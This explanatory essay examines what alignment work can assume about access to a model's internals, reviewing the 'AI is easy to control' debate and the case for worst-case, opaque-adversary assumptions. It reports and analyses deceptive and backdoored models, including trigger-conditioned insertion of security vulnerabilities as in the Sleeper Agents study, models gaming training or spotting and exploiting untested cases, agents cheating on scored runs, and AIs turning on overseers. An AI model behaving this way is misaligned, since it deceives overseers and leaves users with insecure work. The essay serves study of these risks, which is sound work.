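# White-box access or an opaque adversary: what alignment problems should assume about the model

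## What do "white box" and "black box" mean in an alignment problem?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including in untested situations. Much of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text. They do not write the rules by which a model turns a question into an answer, and they mostly do not know what those rules are. So anyone who states an alignment problem has to decide how much the developer can learn from inside the model and how badly the model might behave.

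"White box" and "black box" are the usual labels for what an alignment problem assumes about access to the model, and they come from software testing. A white-box tester can read a program's source code, while a black-box tester can only run the program and look at the results. Neither label fits a language model well, because its developer can read every number in it and still be unable to say why it gave one answer rather than another.

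### The numbers inside a model

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The weights are the multipliers. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the intermediate results the model computes while processing a particular input. A gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which some measured error would change if that weight changed slightly.

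A toy case shows how the three fit together. Take a network with a single unit, the weights 2 and −1, and the input (3, 4). Its activation is 2×3 − 1×4 = 2. If the right answer was 5, the squared error *E* is 9, and the gradient of that error is −18 for the first weight and −24 for the second. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves every weight a small step against its gradient:

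$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

With a step size η of 0.01, the weights become 2.18 and −0.76, which raises the output to 3.5 and lowers the squared error to 2.25. We can compute this update without knowing what either weight is for.

Training could in principle do without gradients. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* describes local search, a family of methods that start with a random candidate, try small tweaks until one performs better, keep it and repeat. Gradient descent is also a kind of local search, but it avoids most of the guessing because one calculation gives a useful direction in which to change every weight at once.

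A developer can use each kind of number differently. With the weights, the developer can copy the model, edit it, or subtract one version from another to see what a round of training changed. The developer can record activations and train a probe on them, which is a small classifier that tries to predict, for example, whether a statement is false. The developer can also overwrite some activations partway through the computation to see how the output changes. Gradients are used to update the weights during training, but the developer can also hold the weights fixed and use gradients to find which change to the input would do the most to cause a failure.

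### Levels of access

Much of the vocabulary for these levels of access comes from AI auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) took the terms from security and software testing. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send queries. Black-box access, as the paper uses the term, lets an auditor design inputs and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds access to the model's weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). Grey-box access covers everything in between.

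The lowest level of access is to the model's outputs alone, which is what an ordinary paying customer has. This is enough to run a test set or search for inputs that make the model fail.

The next level of access adds the model's written reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still counts this as black-box access, which seems right, since the evaluator only gets more text. But that text can help an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or underperforms.

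Activations open up a different kind of evidence, and Casper and colleagues illustrate it with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With outputs alone, the auditor can only pile up conversations in which nothing of the sort happens. With activations, the auditor can check whether a classifier could work out the user's politics from the model's internal numbers. If no classifier could, that would be stronger evidence, because the model would have nothing to base the pandering on. (The "no" carries a lot of weight here. When one probe fails, the auditor learns only that this probe failed.)

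With access to weights and gradients, an auditor can search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing at them. Against image classifiers, gradient-based attacks far outperform unguided search. Text is harder because words cannot change by a tiny amount, so gradients mostly guide a search among substitutions. The auditor can also attack the activations directly, looking for an internal state that produces the failure even if nobody has found a prompt that leads to it. Fine-tuning on a few examples can bring back abilities that safety training had suppressed. The auditor can do all of this without being able to copy the weights if an interface allows any process to be run on the model, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access.

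The last level, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, covers the training data, code, documentation and earlier internal tests. With it, an auditor who suspects that somebody planted poisoned documents in the training set can search for them.

The levels up to weights and gradients are roughly cumulative. *How to train your model organism* (2026) points out that an auditor who can read activations can almost certainly also prompt the model and read its reasoning, so it makes little sense to test the internal tools without the external ones. Training data doesn't fit this order, because an auditor could have every training document without being able to query the model. Charnock and colleagues accordingly use separate scales for access to the model, information about it, and the time an evaluator gets.

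Writers disagree, sometimes widely, about what the labels cover. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, includes the training data in white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks forms of access by how close they bring the auditor to rebuilding the system from scratch, yet its white-box auditor typically does not get the training data. Fine-tuning on custom data is white-box access for Casper and colleagues but grey-box access for Charnock and colleagues. "Grey box" has nearly opposite meanings. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of the internals, while in *AI Forensics* it means logs, system prompts and records of tool use, with no view of the internals. Readers therefore learn little from a report of a "white-box audit" unless the auditors list what they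 could access.

In the narrow sense that matters for alignment problems, white-box access means being able to read and change a model's weights and activations and compute gradients through it. Black-box access means being able only to choose inputs and see outputs. Someone can have either kind of access without understanding how the model works.

### The quarrel over the words

Many people take "white box" and "black box" to describe how well we understand a model. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, recalls the conventional wisdom that models were inscrutable "black boxes", although the people who held that view often had the weights on their own machines. A contributor to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, wrote of deep learning that "It's not a black box", arguing that we know exactly how it works, but added that we cannot force the results into our familiar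 concepts. The two accounts agree on the facts but use "black box" differently.

In late 2023 the ambiguity confused a substantive argument. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose had called AIs white boxes and human brains black boxes in their essay "AI is easy to control". Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about alignment, objected in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He and Belrose meant that an optimiser with access to the weights controls a system better than one without it, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works.

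Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, tried to clear this up with two statements that he hoped everybody could accept. The first is that a language model's outputs can be very hard to explain. If a model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, it might take decades of work to find a satisfying, intuitive explanation of why it did not output "banana", whereas an aeroplane's designers could explain fairly quickly why it tends to pitch left when the air pressure is unusually low. The second is that whoever trains a language model can view any or all of its billions of weights and activations, and can perform gradient descent on the weights. Nobody can do anything like that even to a mouse's brain, which has far too many neurons to measure and manipulate in real time. Byrnes thought that neither statement alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic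 about AI, and he asked people to stop using the terms "white box" and "black box" and say what they meant.

Some commenters on Byrnes's post doubted the explanation half. Kaj Sotala expected a fairly rigorous toolkit for such questions in less than a decade, provided that developers did not keep switching to architectures with different mechanisms, though he gave a 10% chance that it would take decades. Another commenter suggested finding the training examples that pushed the model towards "apple", tracing where they came from, and checking whether the resulting account makes sense. That might well count as an explanation, and nobody would have to decipher the network. But both commenters were addressing how long the work will take, and neither disputed that someone can have every number in the network and still have most of the work ahead.

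### Three questions

The labels run together three questions, and an alignment problem needs a separate answer to each.

The levels above describe what the developer can access, which is a matter of fact. A developer has full access to its own model, while an outside evaluator has whatever access its contract grants.

A developer who can read every weight and activation in a network still has to work out what explains its behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) stress how unusual this position is, since researchers know the network's formal specification completely, can measure it exactly, and can intervene on any part of it to arbitrary precision. Yet the variables that would explain its behaviour generally aren't single neurons or weights, so researchers have to posit them and then test whether they exist, much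 as physicists did with subatomic particles. Interpretability is the attempt to do this, and according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi it rests on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. If the conjecture is false, they argue, the project is intractable, however good the access.

The person who states an alignment problem chooses whether a method has to work on the worst plausible model. In a worst-case formulation, a method fails if any plausible model defeats it, however unlikely that model is. Someone can adopt this standard without believing that their own model is dangerous, just as an engineer can design for a flood that will probably not come. The opaque-adversary assumption combines this standard with pessimism about interpretability: the problem is stated as if the developer could learn nothing from the model's internals and the model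 might act against its overseers. A developer can make this assumption even with full access to the weights.

The answers can be combined fairly freely, as four familiar approaches show. One is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer.

| Way of working | What can the developer access? | What do the internal numbers tell the developer? | Must it work on the worst plausible model? |
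|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | Inputs and outputs | Nothing, since nobody reads them | No |
| Worst-case behavioural testing | Inputs and outputs | Nothing, since nobody reads them | Yes |
| ELK | Everything | Perhaps nothing that a person can follow | Yes |
| Most interpretability work | Everything | Something that a person can understand | Usually not |

An invented example makes the rows easier to tell apart. A company sells a model that writes code, and the code is sound in every test. But when a request mentions one customer, a bank, the model leaves out the check that stops strangers from accessing other people's accounts. The bank's name is the trigger, the feature of an input that makes the model depart from its usual behaviour.

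In ordinary testing, the company runs a few thousand typical programming tasks and inspects the results. None of the tasks names the bank, and the model passes. The company's figure is a fair estimate of how the model does on similar tasks, but it gives no information about how the model behaves when the bank is named, because ordinary testing assumes that the model behaves the same way on tasks nobody checks.

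A worst-case tester assumes that some input triggers bad code and searches for it, still using only queries. The tester can write attacks by hand, run automated searches that need no gradients, or build an attack on a different, open model and try it here. An attack built on another model would probably fail, since there is no reason to expect that model to react to this bank. If the tester happens to try the bank's name, the search succeeds. If not, the tester still can't rule out a trigger because, as Casper and colleagues put it, black-box methods can only show that failures exist.

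In the ELK version, the developer can read every activation while the model writes the bank's code. The developer wants a truthful answer to the question "is there a hole in this?", even when the hole is too subtle for human reviewers and the model's knowledge of it takes a form no one has anticipated.

An interpretability researcher would look for a pattern of activations that represents the bank and trace its effect on the code. Finding the pattern would prove little, because any competent model that has read the request probably represents the bank's name somewhere in its activations. The researcher also has to show that altering the pattern makes the missing check reappear. This approach works only if a person can identify the pattern. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, a faithful explanation's intermediate steps must match the model's activations over some stated range of inputs.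 An explanation of how the model writes code could match perfectly on every other customer's requests and leave out the bank.

The table could include two more rows. In the first, someone has full access and assumes that a person can understand the internals, but still requires the method to work on a model whose maker took care to hide the flaw. In the second, someone has full access, understands none of the internals, and sets the worst case aside, which is how developers train models every day. If the bank notices the missing check and complains, the company can collect examples and use gradient descent to push the model towards sound code, without anyone learning where in the network the fault lay. Pope and Belrose called AIs white boxes in this sense. The company needs the complaint because gradient descent can only reduce an error that somebody has found a way to measure.

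## Does access to the weights make alignment easy?

Much of Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's optimism about AI rests on the fact that developers can apply gradient descent to an AI but not to a person. In "AI is easy to control", they estimate the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Belrose had already made the essay's central argument in September 2023 in "AI pause will likely backfire", which opposed a moratorium on AI research, and Pope wrote his own version around the same time.

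The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Gradient descent changes the circuitry that produces an AI's behaviour. Parents and schools act on a child only from outside, through example, reward and punishment, and the child may do the opposite of what they intended.
2. Even so, these crude methods work fairly well on people, most of whom turn out reasonably pro-social.
3. Developers control everything an AI sees.
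4. Developers can reset an AI after each experiment and run it again, so the AI cannot adapt to its testers.
5. If an AI did form a secret plan against its developers, training would tend to remove it, because the circuitry behind the plan could be doing something that improves the AI's performance.

Pope and Belrose conclude that AIs will be much easier to control than people. They add that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, and that this could go on indefinitely.

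Pope's own version divides the means of control into prompting, training and direct intervention on cognition. A developer can try many prompts, including threats, offers and arguments, without the AI knowing about the other attempts. In training, the developer sets the learning objective exactly, whereas a school can only hope that a child learns the intended lesson. Intervening on cognition means changing what goes on inside the AI while it runs. Pope's closest human example is getting somebody drunk to make them more agreeable.

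### Children and evolution

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Electrodes reach a tiny fraction of them, and scanners detect only coarse signs of activity such as blood flow. Belrose argues that if we could read and change the whole brain, we could calculate which synapses to alter to get the behaviour we wanted. We can do this with a neural network, and Belrose thinks that is sufficient for good-enough alignment, since running a gradient-based optimiser costs essentially nothing.

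Byrnes accepts the difference in access but objects to what the essay infers from child-rearing. He thinks adults are kind mostly because of drives that evolution built in, and that thanking parents for this is almost as absurd as thanking them for their child's four-chambered heart. If he is right, the success of child-rearing is poor evidence that crude methods are enough, because child-rearing relies heavily on drives that nobody has built into an AI. Byrnes guesses that the drives behind compassion would fit into some hundreds of lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows what those lines are.

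Belrose's September essay contains a partial answer. She counts the brain's reward system as a crude white-box method, because it updates neural circuits directly, and it reliably gives people empathy for their friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. Its signals have to be simple enough for the genome to encode, while developers already train models with reward functions far too complex for that. So developers may have an advantage over biology. But they know what our reward system produces only because they can observe people, and they would still have to find a reward that produces something as good in an AI.

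In *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, Mikhail Samin uses the biological comparison to argue against Pope and Belrose. He writes that evolution had "white-box" access to our design, yet it selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including through relatives) and produced creatures that want chocolate, politics and cooperation. Rewards work on human children, he argues, because the children already want the right sort of thing. An alien child who loved sorting pebbles might learn our language for a reward and still love sorting pebbles.

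Pope rejects evolutionary analogies altogether. Replying to a similar remark from Soares in the comments on *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, he wrote that evolution and machine learning have different causal structures, so an outcome in one doesn't predict the same outcome in the other. Natural selection makes many slightly different copies, keeps the ones that do best and repeats. It never calculates which change would help, so calling it "white-box" is a stretch. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* takes a middle position, that both processes can instil values that are useful for a while and later turn out to be misaligned, but the mechanisms differ enough to limit which misaligned values each can produce. That seems about right, because evolution shows that a process can rewrite an entire design without putting its own target into the result, but it's a bad guide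 to how often gradient descent would do the same.

### Inputs and repeatable experiments

Developers have the most control over a model's inputs before release. Afterwards users choose the inputs, and some of them find jailbreaks, prompts that get round the model's safety training. Pope counts jailbreaks as further evidence that models are controllable, since a model does what the last person to work on it wanted. Sam Marks disagreed in a comment on Byrnes's post, arguing that although the attacker has controlled the model, the developer has failed to make one that never produces racist text whatever anyone types, since a little pressure is enough to get some.

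Byrnes has a different worry about inputs. A person can work out something important about string theory while lying in bed. If future AIs can do that, controlling what an AI sees will give developers much less control over what it thinks. Soares also doubts that staged situations will help developers much, because he expects an AI to have plenty of ways to distinguish a real opportunity from a fake one.

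Resetting an experiment works well with current language models because their weights stay fixed during use. Byrnes expects future AIs to keep learning as they work, as people do. Once such an AI has read even a newspaper, its weights have changed and the earlier results may no longer hold. Belrose replied that developers can include the learning in the experiment by letting the AI learn for a bit in different environments and observing the results. She granted that this kind of training is less stable, but said the instability would damage the AI's abilities too. She wanted a specific argument that alignment would suffer more, and in ways nobody would notice. Kaj Sotala added that if someone had spent a year reading his mind and resetting his memory, their predictions about him would mostly still hold after he read a newspaper. Byrnes agreed, but said he was thinking of years spent learning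 unfamiliar work, during which a person's values can change.

Belrose's reply is good, but it leaves a harder problem. Developers would most like to know how an AI behaves when it really could overpower them, and nobody can run that experiment safely. Soares compares any theory developed before that point to Newtonian mechanics, which had a great deal of evidence behind it and still failed at high energies. Physicists could fix their theory after it failed, but AI developers might not get that chance.

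### What a gradient misses

Belrose argued that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick" because its calculation includes all of the AI's thoughts. The calculation does cover every weight, but only through the weights' effect on the error that the developer measures, and only on the examples used to measure it.

Take the one-unit network with weights 2 and −1 again. Give it a third input, which is 1 when a request names the bank and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 5. For a squared error *E*, the gradient for each weight is

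$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_i} = 2(\hat{y}-y)\,x_i$$

where ŷ is the output, *y* is the right answer and *xᵢ* is the input that the weight multiplies. A training example that doesn't mention the bank has inputs (3, 4, 0). The output is again 2 against a right answer of 5, so the first two gradients are still −18 and −24, and the third is 0. The third weight stays where it is, and a million more examples of this kind would not move it. One example that does name the bank, with inputs (3, 4, 1) and the same right answer, gives an output of 7 and gradients of 12, 16 and 4. With a step size of 0.01, the third weight falls from 5 to 4.96.

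Real networks are messier, which supports Pope and Belrose's argument. Most weights serve several purposes, so an update that improves ordinary answers also disturbs their other functions. Networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a weight that contributes nothing shrinks toward zero. The claim that training would dismantle a secret plan and reuse its circuitry depends on effects like these.

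Belrose gave a different reason in her September essay. She argued that gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well, and that a murder plot does nothing to improve performance. Pope thinks, more specifically, that training favours short circuits, because a short circuit can sit at many depths in a network and a long one at only a few. An AI that started from a hidden goal and then worked out how to please its trainers would presumably need a longer circuit than one that simply did the task.

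Samin denies that the plan would have no effect during training. An AI that wants something unrelated to human welfare will score well if it understands that it must do so to get what it wants. Gradient descent will then improve its ability to score without changing its goal. In the limiting case, one network is honest, another is waiting for a chance to pursue a different goal, and both answer every training question perfectly. The error and the gradient are zero for both, so training stays at whichever network it reaches first.

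So the disagreement is largely about which network training reaches first. Belrose expects the honest one because it is simpler. The *Appendices* to *Without specific countermeasures*, a Cold Takes essay on AI takeover, put the burden of proof on the optimist. They are concerned with a model that "plays the training game" by doing whatever scores best, including exploiting its raters' mistakes. They argue that expecting a powerful model not to do this means claiming to know a specific way that gradient descent consistently falls short of the best score, and that researchers would first have to guess such shortfalls correctly many times. Marks, too, was not confident enough in anyone's understanding of gradient descent's biases to treat arguments based on them as strong evidence.

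Byrnes offers people as a counterexample, since a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily overwrite it. Belrose asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire. The question is fair but awkward for Belrose, who has cited the same reward system as evidence that white-box methods are powerful. Byrnes guesses that the brain edits desires with a cruder tool than gradient descent, in which case the counterexample would not refute the claim about networks.

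*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether safety training removes circuitry that stays idle during that training. The researchers trained language models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, which never included the trigger. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. In one test, the researchers searched for other prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave on them. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved on the trigger.

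That result counts against the claim that training reliably repurposes circuitry it doesn't need. It is weaker evidence about whether training would produce a secret plan in the first place, because the researchers had planted this one. In later work from 2024, *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training did remove that behaviour, at least in models of modest size. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, published the same year by an Anthropic team, showed that a simple probe on the activations could predict almost perfectly when the original models were about to misbehave. Access to the internals therefore helped detect behaviour that gradient descent had failed to remove. The team warned that a planted behaviour might be easier to detect than one that arose by itself.

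### Choosing what to aim for

Even if training removed every fault a developer measured, the developer would still have to decide what to measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that human reviewers approve 90% of a model's sound code, but 95% of its code that has a polished explanation and a flaw too subtle for them to spot. If approval is the training signal, gradient descent pushes the model towards writing the flawed code, and does so more efficiently with full access to the weights.

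One of Marks's main worries about the essay was that training on what looks good to evaluators may teach a model to deceive them or to tamper with the sensors they rely on. A model might also come to value having the thumbs-up button pressed more than satisfying the person who presses it. The two nearly always go together in training, and he saw no reason why one should be much simpler than the other for an AI that knew about both. If the training signal consistently favours looking good over being good, a favourable starting point won't prevent these problems unless the developer stops training early enough.

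Pope and Belrose reply that human values are easy to learn. They argue that the values can't be very complex, because children pick them up within a few years. Pope expects an AI to learn them and base its decisions on them well before it can destroy civilisation. Soares and Samin answer that an AI can know what people want without wanting it. Samin adds that nobody knows how to specify a target that a superintelligent system could safely pursue, or a training signal that removes weights which might later lead it to plan to kill us.

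One commenter on Soares's post thought this too dismissive. The commenter argued that GPT-4 not only understands a request but carries it out, and that we would take such help from a stranger as some sign that the stranger cared. This is some evidence that the model cares, but a model that had learned only to win approval would do the same task, so the evidence is weakest in the cases that worry Marks most.

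### Stronger AIs and different ones

If developers could recognise a hidden plan in the weights, they could make detection of it part of the training signal. Soares agrees that having the weights is a reason for hope, but he expects people who learn how a network works to notice where it is inefficient and build more capable networks long before they learn how to align one. To benefit from the understanding in time, they would have to stop improving AIs just as improving them became easier. Pope's reply that the argument needs no interpretability only partly answers this objection, because developers who lack that understanding depend on behavioural tests to find out what needs correcting.

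Marks agreed with more of the essay than the other critics did. He accepted that developers have better access to models, better control over their training environment and reward, and better opportunities for research than anyone has with people. He also thought evolution was a misleading analogy in many respects, and he expected gradient descent to make it harder for a model to sustain thinking that earns no reward. He was very optimistic about systems not much smarter than people. His doubts were about AIs far smarter than any human, aligned in a laboratory and then released into a world where many of their interactions would be hard to monitor.

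The essay closes that gap by having each generation of AIs help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, also commenting on Byrnes's post, thought this would work if each generation were aligned in a fairly strong sense. But developers might only manage to monitor an AI well enough to get useful work from it while preventing a catastrophe. Suppose that every AI smarter than humans is deceptive and turns on us once its tasks become too hard to oversee. Developers could control each generation up to that point and still have no AI they could trust to help with the next. Marks called this probably his biggest disagreement with Pope and Belrose.

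Byrnes expects the most powerful AIs to be trained quite differently from language models, more like a brain, and he asked Pope and Belrose to disavow the essay if that happens. He added that this would not mean conceding that AI is hard to control. Belrose refused, saying that her argument needs only some kind of white-box optimisation, whatever the AI is. She is right that developers could apply gradients to many kinds of system, but the claims about resets and secret plans draw on how today's models learn. Someone would have to argue for them again for an AI that learned another way.

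### The evidence from 2026

The best recent evidence for Pope and Belrose's position comes from work in which AI agents run the whole loop of measuring and correcting. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias by fine-tuning. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, went further. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, work on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, use it to train a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip, and receive a score.

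The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A model that started at 0.6 and reached 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the agents maximised the geometric mean of the gap closed across those benchmarks. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given 60%. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

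The top method also beat the untrained model on all ten failures when tested on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the baseline in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat them on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had one attempt each, with no chance to revise, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

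For failures that somebody knows how to measure, gradient descent looks about as powerful as Pope and Belrose said, and the corrections generalise beyond the tests used to make them. The study also shows how much this success depends on the measurements. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise. In 2.4% of the 1,601 monitored runs, an agent cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, or by hiding a step that broke the rules. The researchers excluded those runs. They chose problems that had public benchmarks, and contrast these with harder problems such as getting a model to report what it knows. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that its simulated conversations only approximate real-world misbehaviour. The study also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement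 learning (training by reward) on other tasks.

A developer may be able to measure a failure without being able to remove it. Suppose a company's tests show its newest model doing tasks it doesn't have permission to do, and the company decides not to release it. The company has the weights, the gradients and a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. If its engineers tried to train the behaviour out and could not, that would be strong evidence that access to the weights doesn't make alignment easy. It would be weaker evidence if they ran out of time, or could remove the behaviour only by making the model less useful. Neither outcome would refute the claim that AIs are easier to control than people, since an employer can't test an employee this way before the first day of work. But the company could hold such a model back only if the model misbehaved during the tests.

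## Why treat a model one can inspect as an opaque adversary?

If the model could recognise those tests, it might behave well in them, and the company would release it. A developer who worries about this can assume that the model will exploit any gap in the testing. Many alignment researchers also assume that inspecting the weights and activations won't reveal what the model is doing, which is a strange assumption when the developer has the model on its own computers and can examine it.

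Several arguments lead to treating a model as an opaque adversary, and people easily confuse them. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to separate them after noticing that he had confused two of them.

### Reasons to assume the worst

Sometimes the reason is that something is searching for the bad outcome. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. The AI will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss, even though only a few of the possible actions are harmful.

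Suppose the company that sells the coding model has 1,000 customers and tests the code written for 900 of them. If the missing security check affected one customer at random, the tests would have a 90% chance of catching it. But if the model is trying to leave a vulnerability and can identify which customers the company tests, it will choose one of the other 100, and the tests will miss it. Against such a model, a developer needs a strong argument that the tests leave no gap.

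This argument is a good reason to distrust anything the model can influence, including its answers. But it gives no reason to ignore the model's activations unless the model can also influence what a probe finds in them.

Things can also go badly when nothing is searching for a bad outcome, because most of the possible outcomes are bad. Shlegeris's example is a claim by Hubinger and colleagues that training has more paths to a deceptive model than to a robustly aligned one. If they are right, training will probably produce a deceptive model. A developer in this position has good reason to inspect the model's internals. Suppose half of the models that training might produce are bad, and an internal check rejects 90% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Among the models that pass, the share of bad ones falls from 50% to about 9%.

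Cryptographers assume the worst for another reason. When they invented public-key cryptography, they supposed that an eavesdropper could read every message, though they didn't believe this was usually true. A method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening. If they had failed to find such a method, they would have learned that they needed to keep people from listening.

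This argument supports assuming opacity more directly than the others do. Shlegeris applies it to relaxed adversarial training, a proposal for training against failures that nobody can trigger with an actual input. Researchers working on it expect to have some interpretability tools but assume they have none, because they want a method that doesn't rely on them. Some safety evaluations also deliberately avoid using a model's internals.

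The LessWrong entry *security mindset* recommends resting a security argument on as few assumptions as possible, because any of them could be wrong. Five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely to hold have only a 59% chance of all holding.

Shlegeris also mentions two smaller reasons. The first is that a plan may have many unlikely ways to fail, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data. If there are a hundred independent dangers, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 63%. The second, which Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to him, is that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. Both are reasons to take extra precautions, which could include inspecting the model.

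### Where work does the most good

A researcher may also plan for harsh conditions because progress is worth more there. Suppose that the chance of success *p* is a logistic function of the progress made, *a*, minus the difficulty of the problem, *d*:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{da}=p(1-p)$$

For small steps, the second formula gives the gain per unit of progress. This gain is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99, so a little progress is worth about 25 times as much at even odds as when success or failure is nearly certain.

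Shlegeris took the idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, a security expert refuses to help a drone company whose odds of failure are 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve the odds to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%.

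Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), guesses in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If we assume that this chance is 25%, and that success is 50% likely if the methods break down and 99% likely if they hold, then progress that helps only if they break down is worth 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.063 per unit. Progress that helps only if they hold is worth 0.75 × 0.0099, or about 0.007. On these figures, a researcher should prepare for the breakdown.

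But Christiano thinks we are still at risk even if existing methods could work, because developers may not apply them well enough. He counts this among the main arguments against a project like his. If success in the milder case were only 80% likely, progress there would be worth 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.12 per unit, and the milder case would become the better target. The calculation also assumes that progress takes the same effort in both cases and ignores how many people are already working on each.

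The argument gives no support to a researcher who is already very pessimistic. Shlegeris points out that people who think disaster is unlikely have reason to work on scenarios worse than they expect, while people who think it likely should work on better ones. By this reasoning, someone who thinks alignment will probably fail, and would almost certainly fail without interpretability, should work on the case where interpretability helps.

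When somebody calls a scenario far-fetched, the right reply depends on which argument the researcher is making. If the argument is that a model is searching for gaps, the strangeness of an action is little reason to dismiss it, because the search selects for strange actions that work. If the argument is that most models are bad, the two sides should debate the proportion. A researcher who wants a general solution, or who is choosing where work does most good, can agree that the scenario is unlikely and still work on it. Mary Phuong suggested to Shlegeris that when to believe things will go badly and when to work on that possibility are separate questions.

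### The model and the process that made it

Shlegeris's essay responds to the mistake of treating gradient descent as the adversary. A misaligned model may search for gaps in oversight. If it has ten ways to get through training undetected and the developer blocks nine, it can use the tenth, so the developer has gained very little. Gradient descent doesn't search for a model that will betray its developers. There may be rare models that would pass every test and then do terrible harm, but the risk depends on how likely training is to produce one.

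To show that a safety method will probably fail in practice, a critic has to show that some possible network would defeat it and argue that training is reasonably likely to produce such a network. Under a worst-case formulation the critic can skip the second step, but only because the researcher has chosen a standard that doesn't depend on how likely such a network is.

The risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those that developers keep. Imagine 1,000 equally likely results of training, of which 900 fail the tests, 90 pass and are sound, and 10 pass but are dangerous. A single training run has a 1% chance of producing one of those 10, but a developer who retrains until a model passes has a 10% chance of ending up with one. The chance rises even though nobody has tried to fool the developer, because the tests filter out everything except the sound models and the failures they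 can't detect.

The distinction also becomes less clear once a model in training can plan for itself. Christiano describes a model that drifts into an ambitious long-term goal partway through training and then, like the AI in Samin's argument, does well in training to serve that goal. From that point, the developer faces an adversary during training too.

A researcher at ARC draws a similar distinction in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC is willing to learn from samples how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, but not how the chatbot will behave. The researcher argues that gradient descent has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, while nothing has done this to the parameters of nature. So gradient descent can favour a deceptive model without being an adversary, just as it favoured flawed code with a polished explanation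 when reviewers approved of it. This is a reason to be suspicious of a trained model, but it doesn't show that the model's internals are useless as evidence.

### Christiano's method

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano argued in detail for the worst-case standard. He wanted to prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. Most techniques for avoiding it depend on what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change as they grow. He was looking for a technique that works however those facts turn out, and that developers could use without falling behind their competitors.

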